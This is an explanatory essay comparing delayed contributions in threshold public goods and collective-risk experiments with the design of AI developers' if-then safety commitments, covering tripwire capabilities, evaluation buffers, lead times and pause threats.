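# Procrastination in threshold public goods games and the design of if-then AI safety commitments

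## The contribution game and the if-then commitment

A threshold public goods game is an experiment in which a group gets a shared benefit only if its members' contributions reach a set total. Economists, psychologists and biologists use such games to study how people behave when each member of a group would rather let the others pay for something the group needs. In some versions, members pay in instalments over several rounds, knowing from the start how much the group must raise and by when. Even so, they tend to pay late, and many groups fall slightly short.

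An if-then commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards will be in place. The developer also promises to hold the model back or stop developing it until they are. Several leading AI companies have published policies along these lines since 2023. These commitments require costly safeguards only after somebody has observed the danger.

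Groups in the contribution game can pay late even when they know both the target and the deadline. Few if any studies have directly tested what this implies for if-then commitments, which require action only after someone has seen the danger. Experimenters have measured how people pay in the game, and there is a public record of what AI companies promised and did, but any conclusion about the companies drawn from the game is an inference.

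### The rules of the game

The best-known version with instalments is the collective-risk social dilemma, which the evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 with climate change in mind. In this threshold game, the members of a group that misses the target may lose all the money they kept. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), a study of the same game, compares its lack of partial success to the goal of keeping warming within 1.5 °C, which the world either meets or misses.

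Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, all players take home whatever they have not paid in. If it holds less, they lose their remaining money with a probability they know in advance, which Milinski's team set at 90%, 50% or 10%. Players never get their contributions back. The contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change if the group succeeded, and benefited no one if it failed.

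Other researchers have used these rules for comparison. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), for example, reports an experiment on unequal starting sums with the unchanged 90% version as its baseline.

The target is €120, half of the €240 that the six players hold between them. The fair share is €20 per player, or €2 in every round, which would exactly meet the target if everyone paid it. A free rider pays less than the fair share and relies on the others to make up the difference.

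### What each choice is worth

If the risk is 90% and nobody pays anything, each player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40, worth €4 on average. If all six pay the fair share, each keeps €20 for certain. The table adds two more complicated outcomes.

| What the players do over ten rounds | Account | Expected take-home at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | €0 | €4 each |
| All six pay €20 | €120 | €20 each |
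| Four pay €30, two pay nothing | €120 | €10 for each payer, €40 for each free rider |
| Five pay €20, one pays €18 | €118 | €2 for each of the five, €2.20 for the sixth |

In the last row, a group that stops €2 short does worse than a group that contributes nothing, because its members have spent half their money and still face the same risk of losing the rest.

Game theorists call an outcome of such a game a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Everyone paying €20 is a Nash equilibrium. A player who cut their payment to €18 would save €2 but make the group miss its target, exchanging a certain €20 for an expected €2.20. Paying nothing would bring an expected €4, still far below €20, and paying more than €20 would bring no benefit.

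Unfortunately, nobody paying is also a Nash equilibrium. One player can put in at most €40, a third of the target, so a lone contributor only reduces the sum they have at stake. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* that the game has many more equilibria. Any split that exactly meets the target is an equilibrium, provided that no player pays more than the expected loss from failure, which is €36 at 90% risk. The unfair outcome in the table, where four players pay €30 each and two pay nothing, qualifies because each payer keeps €10 and would expect only €4 after quitting. A player can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still not know which split the other five have in mind.

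The financial case for paying weakens quickly as the risk falls. At a 50% risk, members of a group that pays nothing can expect to keep €20 each, the same amount they would have left after paying their fair share. At 10%, they can expect to keep €36 each, so paying makes no financial sense. The 90% version is the most informative for studying delay, because the group has a clear reason to reach the target.

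None of these payoffs depends on when the money arrives, so €2 contributed in the first round counts for as much as €2 in the tenth. But the cap on payments creates a point of no return. Six players who all pay the maximum of €4 raise €24 in a round, so the group needs at least five rounds to collect €120. If the account is empty after round five, the group can succeed only if every player pays €4 in every remaining round. A single €2 payment would put the target out of reach. On an even schedule, the account would already hold €60 at that stage, and the group could still make up for many low payments.

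Procrastination here means contributing later than the even schedule requires. It is not necessarily a mistake, since a player who waits keeps the money in hand and learns what the others are doing, which may well be worth something. But the group loses its margin for error by waiting, and in the experiments, real groups delayed much of their contributions until the second half of the game.

### How an if-then commitment works

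The policy format goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. To keep protections ahead of these capabilities, it proposed that each developer state which capabilities its current protections could not handle, what protections it would need, and how it would test for those capabilities in time. The developer should also be prepared to pause if its protections fell behind, and should let outsiders check that it was keeping its commitments.

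Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea and later joined the AI company Anthropic, explained it for a wider public in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The primer works through one example. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon capable of mass killing, and very few of those people want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model.

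The commitment starts from a tripwire capability, a level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's candidate is the ability to coach a malicious person so that they have a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. These details matter because a developer that would prefer not to have crossed the tripwire could more easily dispute a vaguer one.

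The capability evaluation comes next and tests whether a model can do the dangerous thing. The ideal test would ask amateurs to build the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group that lacked the model, but nobody can safely run it. Developers can instead set people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which takes time and money, or ask the model chemistry and biology questions, which was the usual practice in 2024. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have reached it.

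In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed closing that gap with "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run. If a model passed them, there would be no practical way left to show that it lacked the capability, and the developer should arguably act as though the model had it.

In the weapons example, the commitment then specifies two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so refusals are of little use without good security. Neither safeguard was easy to provide when Karnofsky was writing. Users could still "jailbreak" the leading models,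 getting past their refusals with certain patterns of dialogue.

Under Karnofsky's example commitment, if the safeguards are not ready, the developer should not release the model or even store it. According to the primer, this probably means in practice pausing further development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

When the primer appeared, Karnofsky thought that even the best models were not close to this tripwire. That has changed. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company placed the model below its next threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

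### Why wait for the trigger at all?

Commitments take the if-then form mainly because strong security and reliable refusals are expensive, and restrictions on a model also delay its beneficial uses. A rule that applied these measures to every model would burden many that don't pose the danger in question, while an if-then commitment exempts them.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can also support the same if-then commitment. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect it to produce serious safeguards soon, while those who think the danger is remote can expect little beyond some testing. METR had made the same argument a year earlier, and it is a good one, though limited.

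Karnofsky applied this argument only to some safeguards. Where a quick and cheap measure would remove most of a risk, he recommended adopting it as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. The if-then form is for measures that are very costly or, more importantly, need long preparation and perhaps new inventions. The safeguards that developers are supposed to tie to a trigger therefore tend to have long lead times, meaning a long interval between starting work on a safeguard and having it working. This is awkward, because a late start does the most harm for these safeguards.

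### Strategic delay and built-in delay

Strategic delay arises because each party hopes that others will act or fears acting alone. Hilbe and colleagues considered both motives plausible in the contribution game, where a player may hold back to benefit from the others' payments or to avoid paying into an account that will never reach the target. Laboratory experiments have measured this delay by recording how much each player paid in each round. The motives are harder to observe, because the same late payment can come from greed or from caution.

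Built-in delay comes from a rule that requires action only after an event has been observed. It can affect even a single developer that has no competitors and fully intends to keep its promise. If that developer needs 18 months to build a safeguard and starts work on the day a test shows the dangerous capability, it must either shelve the model for 18 months or run it without the safeguard. The delay follows from the rule and the lead time, so no experiment is needed to show that it exists, but how long it lasts in practice is an empirical question.

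Governments can delay legislation in the same way. An article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, warned in 2024 that a law might come too late if legislators waited for a model to cross a tripwire and then took 24 months to pass it. The article still argued that it was too early to write specific if-then commitments into law, because people knew so little about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them.

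The delay can also begin before the commitment is triggered. A contributor to the online discussion *Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice* objected that METR's proposal ties action to the risks that developers notice, which may be fewer than the risks that exist. If a test misses a capability for six months, the total delay is those six months plus the lead time.

Karnofsky's version of the format includes two features that soften the problem. One is planning ahead, so a company that expects a model to reach the tripwire in a given number of years can draw up a roadmap and staff its security and safeguards teams accordingly. The other is a buffer between the capability level that triggers the commitment and the level thought to be dangerous.

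Anthropic's policy at the time, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, shows how a buffer works. The company committed to testing its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources that go into training. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and has four times the effective compute by the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger level. The buffer guards against overshooting between tests, but it does not guarantee enough time to build a missing safeguard, which depends on the safeguard's lead time and how fast training is growing. The policy relied on a pause to provide that time.

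The threat of a pause gives a developer a strong reason to begin its security work early, even though the rule does not oblige it to, because an unprepared company would have to stop training. That reason is only as strong as the threat, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to pause unilaterally.

Strategic delay can enter at the same point, because the commitment leaves the starting date open and each company can wait to see whether its rivals are spending money on safeguards before it spends its own. The early proposals made some allowance for the fear of acting alone. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggested that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for cases where a developer that ignored such rules was close to building a more capable model. METR had proposed something similar, on condition that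 the company openly admit that its development was no longer safe. Such a clause is reasonable from any one company's point of view, but it makes the promise depend on what competitors do as well as on what the tests find. Moving the trigger earlier would therefore shorten the built-in delay without necessarily getting a company that is waiting for the others to act.

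## When laboratory groups pay, and how narrowly they fail

Milinski's team ran the 2008 experiment with 30 groups of six students, ten groups at each level of risk. When the risk of losing everything was 90%, five of the ten groups collected the €120. At 50% risk one group did, and at 10% none did. The failures at 10% are unsurprising given the low risk, but the five at 90% are harder to understand.

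The five groups also came close, collecting €112.80 on average, which was €7.20 short of the target, or €1.20 per player. Each game involved sixty decisions about paying, and four more payments of €2 would have closed the average gap.

The average member of a failing group had paid €18.80 and still held €21.20, with a 10% chance of keeping it. Their expected earnings were therefore €2.12, compared with €4 for a member of a group that paid nothing. Each extra euro lowers a group's expected earnings until the account reaches the target, so groups that narrowly miss it do worse than groups that miss it by more.

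A failed attempt costs players less when the risk is higher. At 90% risk, the average player in a group that ends on €112.80 can expect €1.88 less than if the group had paid nothing. At 50%, the same near miss would leave the average player with an expected €10.60 instead of €20, a loss of €9.40. A player who doubts the rest of the group therefore has little to lose by continuing to pay at 90% risk, but much more at 50%.

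### Did the groups wait until the last rounds?

People who cite the 2008 experiment sometimes exaggerate the delay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes groups that stayed below the fair share until the end of the game and succeeded, if they did, by paying more in the last rounds. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) wrote in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that most groups narrowly missed the target when the risk was high, although half of the groups reached it at 90% risk. Hilbe and colleagues were more careful and reported a significant tendency to delay contributions towards the second half of the game.

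Almost all the groups began at the fair share. Their payments then fell below it, but at 90% risk they rose again in the second half of the game. These high-risk groups typically made up most of the shortfall, though not always all of it.

Such a slip can be small. Suppose a group pays €12 in the first round and €10 in each of the next four. Halfway through the game it has €52 instead of €60, and it needs €13.60 a round in the remaining rounds. If one player moves from €2 to €4 a round and the others pay €2, the group collects €14 a round and succeeds. The group can easily afford this, but somebody has to pay more than the fair share to cover what others held back, and each player may reasonably think it should be someone else.

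Payments did not recover in this way at 50% and 10% risk. Many players cut their payments after round six, as you would expect if they had decided to risk the money they had left. The late rise in payments in 2008 therefore occurred only in the high-risk condition, and the evidence for it comes from ten groups.

### High-risk groups after 2008

Some later groups came close to the dramatic version. In *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, Milinski and Marotzke (2022) ran ten groups of nine players at 90% risk and raised the target to €180 to keep the fair share at €20. Average payments were mostly below €2 until the last two rounds. Another 30 groups, the controls in Milinski and Innocenti's (2026) *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, stayed below the even schedule until round eight.

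The pattern was less stable when Milinski and Marotzke changed how the group was organised. They split some groups of nine into three fixed subgroups, each with its own €60 share of the target. Payments in these groups rose from the first half of the game to the second. When the subgroups could also vote to fine one another, the researchers found no significant rise.

Other groups hardly delayed at all. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, repeated the 90% game with 12 groups without mentioning climate change, and eight groups succeeded. Average payments stayed close to the required 12 units a round, but dipped slightly after round five and recovered only in round ten. The 2008 groups were catching up during that half of the game. Wicker (2025), in *Threshold Public Good Games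 with Temporal Contribution Dynamics*, also found a nearly straight path of contributions in 30 control groups of five, which played at 70% risk with the climate story.

A group's total can rise steadily even when its members pay unevenly. Fernández Domingos and colleagues observed 72 players, and only 11 put in exactly 2 units every round. In the successful groups, slightly more players paid above half of their fair share in the second half of the game than in the first, which the researchers thought might be compensation for earlier procrastination. Some players apparently paid late and others early, which roughly balanced out in the group's total.

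The clearest counter-example comes from Barcelona. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports an experiment with visitors to a public fair, aged 11 to 73. In 24 valid games, all six players started with €40 and faced a 90% risk, and every group reached the target. The players paid ahead of the even schedule from the start and eased off near the end, when they had reached the target or were close to it. Groups with unequal starting sums did the same.

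Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between this result and the 2008 one. Five of the 34 groups in the two experiments failed, and all five were among the ten groups of 2008. If failures had fallen on groups at random, that would happen only about once in 1,100 tries. Something about the people or the procedure must have differed, but it is hard to say what. The visitors were not unusually well informed about the climate, since 91% of the whole sample failed basic questions on it. They were not especially confident either, since only about a third expected beforehand to reach the goal. Most had never taken part in a social experiment.

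Displaying the running total may also matter. The Barcelona players saw it after every round, whereas the late-paying groups in Milinski's and Innocenti's experiments had to track it with pen and paper. A group that can see it is falling behind may correct the shortfall sooner. None of these experiments varied the display on its own, so this is only a guess.

Practice may help groups to succeed without making them spread their payments evenly across rounds. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues had 15 groups of six play the 90% game three times in a row. Nine groups reached the target in the first game, nine in the second and 13 in the third, though an improvement of that size could be luck. In a parallel version, six players each paid on behalf of a "country" of three people, who could vote them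 out between games. Even in their third game, these representatives paid more in the later rounds than in the earlier ones. This was also true of those who paid less than their fair share overall.

Delay is therefore common in the high-risk game but far from universal. Among groups with the same or very similar payoffs, some have paid late, some early and some evenly throughout, so payoffs alone cannot explain why some groups delay and others don't.

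### Inequality, pledges and the first free payment

The most detailed evidence on whether early payments matter for success comes from *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011), a study of 240 students in 40 groups at the University of Magdeburg. The endowment and target were the same as in 2008, and the risk was 50%.

The computer chose everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, each player had to pay €2 a round. In the other half, three players had to pay €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, so when players began choosing their own payments, three "poor" players had €28 each and three "rich" ones had €40. Either way, the account held €36, which was on schedule. Half of the equal groups and half of the unequal ones could make pledges. After rounds three and seven, each player in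 these groups announced how much they intended to pay in the remaining rounds. Everyone in the group saw the announcements and knew they were not binding.

| Money left at round four | Pledges | Groups reaching €120 | Average total in failing groups | Shortfall per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 5 of 10 | €70.00 | €8.33 |
| Equal | Yes | 7 of 10 | €62.70 | €9.55 |
| Unequal | No | 2 of 10 | €95.50 | €4.08 |
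| Unequal | Yes | 6 of 10 | €88.00 | €5.33 |

Even the equal groups without pledges did much better than the 2008 groups at the same risk, only one in ten of which succeeded. The compulsory start may be part of the reason. By round four each player had already lost €6 and held €34, so giving up was worth an expected €17, while reaching the target at the fair share was worth €20. In 2008 the two options were worth the same at this risk.

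Inequality seems to have hurt and pledges seem to have helped, but each condition had only ten groups. The drop from five successes to two could easily be chance. Even the largest improvement, from two to six when unequal groups could make pledges, falls a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If pledges made no difference, an improvement at least that large would still occur about 8.5% of the time.

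The unequal groups that succeeded did so by undoing the inequality, with rich and poor players each contributing about €20 over the whole game, counting the compulsory rounds. In the failing groups, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Among the poor players, 90% thought that the rich should pay more in the free rounds, compared with 62% of the rich.

The first free payment, in round four, was a good predictor of the outcome. Members of groups that later succeeded paid €1.92 on average, and members of groups that later failed paid €1.25. Among the rich players in unequal groups, the averages were €3.17 and €2.06. The difference for a whole group was about €4, which a single player could have made up with one extra large payment in any of the six remaining rounds.

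Since so little money was at stake in that round, Tavoni and colleagues suggested that early payments matter mainly as a signal of commitment. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot establish it, because the players chose what to pay in round four, whereas the researchers assigned the inequality and the pledges. A group that happens to contain generous people will tend to pay well in round four and in every later round, whether or not anyone reads the early payment as a signal.

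On average, players paid close to what they had pledged. For the last three rounds, the equal groups pledged €29.60 and paid €30, and the unequal groups pledged €32.60 and paid €31.80. A group's chance of success was about 40 percentage points lower when the gap between what a player pledged and paid over the seven free rounds was €10 wider, and about 63 points lower when the same was true of the last three rounds alone. The late gap is partly a result of impending failure, though, because players who see that the target is out of reach have no reason to keep paying what they pledged.

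Payments in round four were similar with and without pledges, so pledges did not make groups pay earlier. The difference appeared late in the game. Equal groups with pledges made 71% more €4 payments in rounds eight to ten than in rounds five to seven. In unequal groups without pledges, large payments became rarer over the same period and refusals to pay became more common. If pledges helped, they did so largely by making the late catch-up more reliable.

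### Narrow misses and wide ones

The failing groups in Magdeburg fell further short than those in 2008. Of the eight equal groups that failed, six ended with €70 or less. The computer had paid in €36 of that, so these groups added at most €34 of the €84 they still needed. They seem to have decided early to take the gamble. Only two of the 12 failing unequal groups ended so low, and many of the others kept trying until the last rounds. Apparently these players were willing to pay, but inequality kept them from agreeing on who should.

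Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, also used a 50% risk and saw groups give up in a similar way. They ran 27 control groups of three, seven or 11 students in Kunming, China. Small early deficits usually grew into large ones. The groups that failed ended further behind than 95% of the failing groups in a simulation where players chose at random, which suggests that their members had deliberately stopped paying. The medium-sized and large groups that succeeded had typically also run up substantial deficits in the first five rounds, but they made a joint effort in the last five.

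In 26 other groups, players could answer a few yes/no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether others should do more, and see one another's answers. Success rates rose from a little over 50% to over 90% in groups of three, and from around 10% to around 20% in groups of 11. Groups that still failed typically fell just short, after the same late effort as the successful ones. Wang's team repeated the experiment with students in northern China and with volunteers from 33 countries, and got similar results.

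This does not fit well with the Magdeburg results. When equal groups with pledges failed there, they missed the threshold by more on average than any other type of group. Only three such groups failed, so the average may mean little. The two kinds of communication also differ. A pledge round shows at once whether the planned payments would be enough, and a group that sees its plans fall far short may give up sooner.

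Wang and colleagues found that players who usually paid the fair amount or more raised their payments as the game went on, and the most generous raised theirs fastest. Players who often paid nothing did not raise theirs. The late effort in these groups therefore came from people who were already paying, and the free riders were not just delaying. In the 2016 experiment, by contrast, even the selfish representatives paid more as the deadline approached.

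Groups facing a high risk can also miss the target by a wide margin. Milinski and colleagues describe a group at 90% risk in which five players paid €80 between them and the sixth paid €22, which left the group €18 short. The averages Wicker reports imply that his failing control groups collected at most about 70 of the 90 units they needed. The 6% shortfall in the 2008 study is an average over five groups and should not be taken as typical of the game.

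### Small groups and small stakes

These experiments have small effective samples because the members of a group react to one another, so 60 students in ten groups yield only ten independent outcomes. If five of the ten groups succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Comparisons of payment paths are somewhat more reliable because each group provides ten rounds of data, though those rounds are not independent of one another.

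Most of the players were university students, and many had taken part in experiments before. In Magdeburg, 88% had taken part in at least three. The Barcelona visitors were mostly new to experiments and behaved very differently, but the two experiments also differed in risk and in several other ways.

Players could lose only the money that the researchers had given them at the start, often €40. Magdeburg students earned €17.23 on average for an hour's session. The Barcelona games took about 82 seconds of decision time in total, so a player who delayed a payment by five rounds delayed it by about 40 seconds.

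## Why waiting can be rational: theory and simulations

Delaying a contribution in a threshold public goods game can be sensible, depending on how the other players respond. Game theorists have studied this by working out which outcomes are stable and by running simulations in which successful strategies spread.

### Which outcomes are stable

Suppose a group's payments add up to exactly €120 and one player, who started with €40, pays c in total. That player keeps 40 − c for certain. If the player pays less and the others do not change their payments, the group fails. The best alternative is then to pay nothing and hope to keep the €40, which happens with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of loss. Sticking to the plan is at least as good if

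40 − c ≥ (1 − p) × 40, or more simply c ≤ 40p.

Hilbe and colleagues put this limit on each player's payments in an equilibrium that meets the target. It is €36 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%. At 10%, six players would pay at most €24 between them, so no plan that reaches the target is stable. At 50%, the limits add up to exactly €120, so the equal split is the only stable plan that reaches it.

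At 90% the limits add up to €216, so six players can divide €120 in roughly 1.2 million ways, in steps of €2, without anyone exceeding €36. The condition concerns only totals, so it does not restrict timing. A player who means to pay €20 in instalments of €0, €2 or €4 can choose from 8,953 schedules.

The calculation assumes that the other players do not react, which is guaranteed only in the last round. If someone holds back in round three, the others may make up the difference, in which case holding back was profitable. A player who wants to avoid covering for others therefore has a reason to contribute late, when fewer rounds remain in which anyone could take advantage.

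### How late a group can leave it

A group's slack is the most it could still raise, at €24 a round, minus the amount it still needs. Slack starts at €120. On the even schedule, it falls by €12 a round, to €60 after round five. If nobody pays, it falls by €24 a round and reaches zero after round five. The group can then reach its target only if everyone pays the maximum in every remaining round.

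A group that looks nearly on schedule can also have little slack left. A group with €100 after round nine is only €8 behind, but it needs €20 of the €24 it can still raise. It can succeed if one player pays nothing or two players pay €2 each, as long as everyone else pays €4. If each player independently has an 80% chance of paying €4 and otherwise pays nothing, the group succeeds about 66% of the time. A group on schedule, with €108, would succeed about 98% of the time.

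At high risk, each player has a strong reason to join this last effort. Take a player with €24 left who expects each of the other five to pay either €4 or nothing. At 90% risk, paying €4 is better if the player thinks each of the others is at least about 28% likely to pay. At 50% risk, that likelihood must be at least about 55%. A late rescue is therefore easier to organise when the risk is higher, which fits the laboratory groups that caught up at 90% risk but not at 50%.

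### Greed and fear

Players have two motives for strategic delay, the hope that others will pay and the fear of wasting money on a failing effort. As the risk rises, the fear should matter less relative to the hope. A wasted payment costs less on average when the risk is high, because the player would probably have lost the money anyway. But if the group succeeds without the payment, the player who withheld it keeps the full amount at any level of risk.

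An experimenter could tell the motives apart only by seeing how a player reacts to other people's payments. A fearful player should start paying once the others have shown they are serious, whereas a free rider should hold back while the account is filling up and pay only when the group would otherwise fail.

The experimenter could also refund contributions to players in a failing group before the draw that decides whether they lose their savings. Players could then no longer waste money by contributing, though they could still gain by letting others pay. If they paid much earlier under this rule, fear of wasting their money was probably holding them back. Any remaining delay would suggest free riding, though some players may wait simply because they see no reason to hurry.

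### Small steps and a reason to finish

The classic argument for paying gradually addresses the fear of being cheated. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to send $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first, because the other might then not pay. If they split the sum into 100 payments of $10,000, each can test the other's good faith and stop at the first missed payment, so neither ever risks more than $10,000 on the other's honesty. The first payment also becomes less risky, because both can see how much they would lose by destroying the trust between them.

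Schelling applied similar reasoning to threats. A donor country that threatens to end all aid if the recipient misuses funds may not be believed, since ending it would hurt both sides. A threat to cut aid a little for each small misuse is more believable, and the donor can show early that it will follow through. When harm builds in steps, Schelling thought it unwise to tie the whole threat to one critical point. This supports a graduated trigger, although he was writing about threats between opponents, not a company's promises about its own conduct.

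His argument for small payments is weak at the end of the sequence. A selfish player would skip the last payment because there is no later one to protect. Players who foresee this would also skip the payment before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier payment.

Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, showed when gradual payment can work despite this problem. In their model, players know the rules and one another's preferences, but in each period they see only the total contributed. They may pay any amount at any time before a final date. If the players have enough time, have similar preferences, and are either patient or able to pay at short intervals, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete the project. When the number of rounds is finite, this requires everyone's benefit to jump when the project is completed.

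*Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) gives an example in which three players have six chips each. A player earns 10 cents for each chip they keep, and every player earns 5 cents for each chip in the group account. When the account reaches 12 chips, every player also receives a 10-cent bonus, for a total of 70 cents each from the account.

With only one round, no player would give more than two chips to complete the project, because each chip costs its giver a net 5 cents and completion brings a bonus of 10 cents. Three players giving two chips each would raise only six, which is not enough, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

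With four rounds, each player can give one chip a round and stop for good if the total ever falls short. A player who follows this plan ends with 90 cents, while one who stops in round one, two, three or four ends with 70, 75, 80 or 85 cents. Quitting never pays, even in the last round, because the final chip brings the bonus. Without the bonus, the last chip would cost 10 cents and return 5, so players would keep it and, expecting others to do the same, would stop giving in earlier rounds too.

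The example does not show that people will contribute gradually. Giving nothing is still an equilibrium with four rounds, and so are plans in which each player gives three chips in one round and one in the next. When Duffy and colleagues ran the game with students in Pittsburgh, players gave more over four rounds than in one. But they did so whether or not there was a completion bonus, and even when they could not see what the others had given. Neither Schelling's reasoning nor Marx and Matthews's explains this well, so having several chances to give must have mattered for another reason.

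The collective-risk game has a much larger bonus, worth €18 at 90% risk to a player with €20 left. This makes the equal split an equilibrium even with only one round. Success is therefore possible without extra rounds, but they may help players settle on it.

### Why extra rounds help and also cause delay

Hilbe and colleagues studied this with a simplified two-player game. With the same sums as in the earlier examples, each player has €40 and the pair needs €40, so the fair share is €20. In the one-round version, a player who pays nothing can expect €40 × (1 − p) when the partner pays €20 or less, because the pair always fails. Paying €20 is better only if the proportion of potential partners who also pay €20 exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is two thirds when the risk p is 60% and one ninth when it is 90%.

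Hilbe's team modelled populations in which strategies become more common when they earn more than average. They started the model from 20,000 random mixtures of strategies. Populations with enough fair payers moved towards everyone paying, and the rest moved towards nobody paying. Even at high risk, a substantial share of populations ended with nobody paying.

In the two-round version, each player can pay €0 or €20 in each round, and can base the second decision on what the partner did in the first. This gives eight strategies. A "conditional cooperator" waits in round one and pays in round two only if the partner has already paid. A "wait and see" player also waits, but pays in round two only if the partner has not. These two strategies correspond closely to the fearful player and the free rider described above, and they look identical in the first round.

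| First player | Second player | Target reached? | Expected take-home at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in round one only | Conditional cooperator | Yes | €20 and €20 |
| Pays in round one only | Wait and see | No | €2 and €4 |
| Pays in round one, and again if the partner has not paid | Wait and see | Yes | €0 and €40 |
| Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | No | €4 and €4 |
| Wait and see | Wait and see | Yes | €20 and €20 |

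Conditional cooperators, who pay only if someone else pays first, make it easier to escape from a state in which nobody pays. Among people who never pay, they earn just as much as everyone else, so they can persist. When someone does pay first, they join in, and both players end up with €20. The one-round game has no conditional cooperators because players can't respond to each other. In the simulations, more of the starting populations learned to reach the target with two rounds than with one, and at intermediate risk most players came to pay early.

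At higher risk, payments moved to the second round. As the risk approached certainty, players were twice as likely to pay in round two as in round one. Once most people are willing to pay, players have little need to encourage others by going first, and an early payer can still lose out to someone who waits and sees. Two players who both wait and see do well, because each finds in round two that the other has not paid, and so pays. Hilbe and colleagues concluded that early payments act as a catalyst, helping cooperation to start and then becoming less common.

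In simulations of larger groups, members responded to the total in the account, and groups did worse as they grew. At one level of risk where pairs almost always reached the target, groups of 12 typically failed. Adding rounds helped, especially at intermediate risk, but some groups still failed when they had 12 rounds and were nearly certain to lose their money if they missed the target. Average earnings were lowest at intermediate risk, where the danger was serious but often not enough to get people to contribute.

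### Waiting as a way to make others pay

Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated the full game with six players and ten rounds, and found a more extreme pattern. When the risk was high, the most common behaviour was to pay nothing for five rounds and the maximum for the next five. Players started later when the cap on payments was higher. With a cap of €2 a round they paid in every round, and with a cap of €10 they waited until round nine.

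A player who has paid nothing by round five can pay at most €20 in the remaining rounds, so the others can no longer hope that this player will cover for them. They have to pay their own fair share or let the group fail. Schelling described the same tactic in the essay that recommends small steps, with the example of a driver who speeds up and visibly cannot stop, so that the other driver has to yield. In the game, all six players can wait like this and still reach the threshold if nobody makes a mistake.

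Paying early leaves more room for error but also makes players easier to exploit. Abou Chakra and Traulsen found that, when the risk was high, populations of early or steady payers were easier to invade than those of late payers. The advantage of waiting depended on early and late payments having the same value. When money in the account earned enough interest, players moved their payments into the first half of the game, although this pattern was less stable.

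### When the loss can come sooner

In all these models the loss can happen only at the end. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. It simulates games of up to four rounds, mostly between two players, in which a loss can happen in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in a single round chosen at random. A loss can take all or part of a player's money. The risk depends on how much the players have paid so far, falling steadily with each payment in some versions and dropping steeply around a threshold in others.

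If a loss is possible in both rounds of a two-round game, a player's expected payoff is

(1 − αp₂) × [(1 − αp₁)(W − c₁) − c₂].

Here W is the player's starting money, c₁ and c₂ are the payments in the two rounds, α is the fraction that a loss takes, and p₁ and p₂ are the risks after each round's payments. A payment in round one lowers both risks, while a payment in round two lowers only p₂. Paying early also effectively costs the player less, because they would probably have lost some of that money before round two anyway.

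Suppose two players have €40 each and need to pay €40 between them over two rounds. Until they have paid it, they face a 90% risk that both lose everything. If the loss can come only at the end, they can each pay €20 in either round and keep €20. If it can come after each round, they still keep €20 each by paying in round one. If they wait until round two, they have only a 10% chance of surviving that long, so they can expect €2 each.

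Abou Chakra and colleagues found that waiting succeeded when players faced a loss at a known time and could nearly eliminate the risk by crossing a threshold. If the loss came in the last round but the risk fell more gradually as contributions rose, players tended to spread their contributions over the game. When losses could recur, players made much of their contribution in the first round, even when a single loss would not have taken everything.

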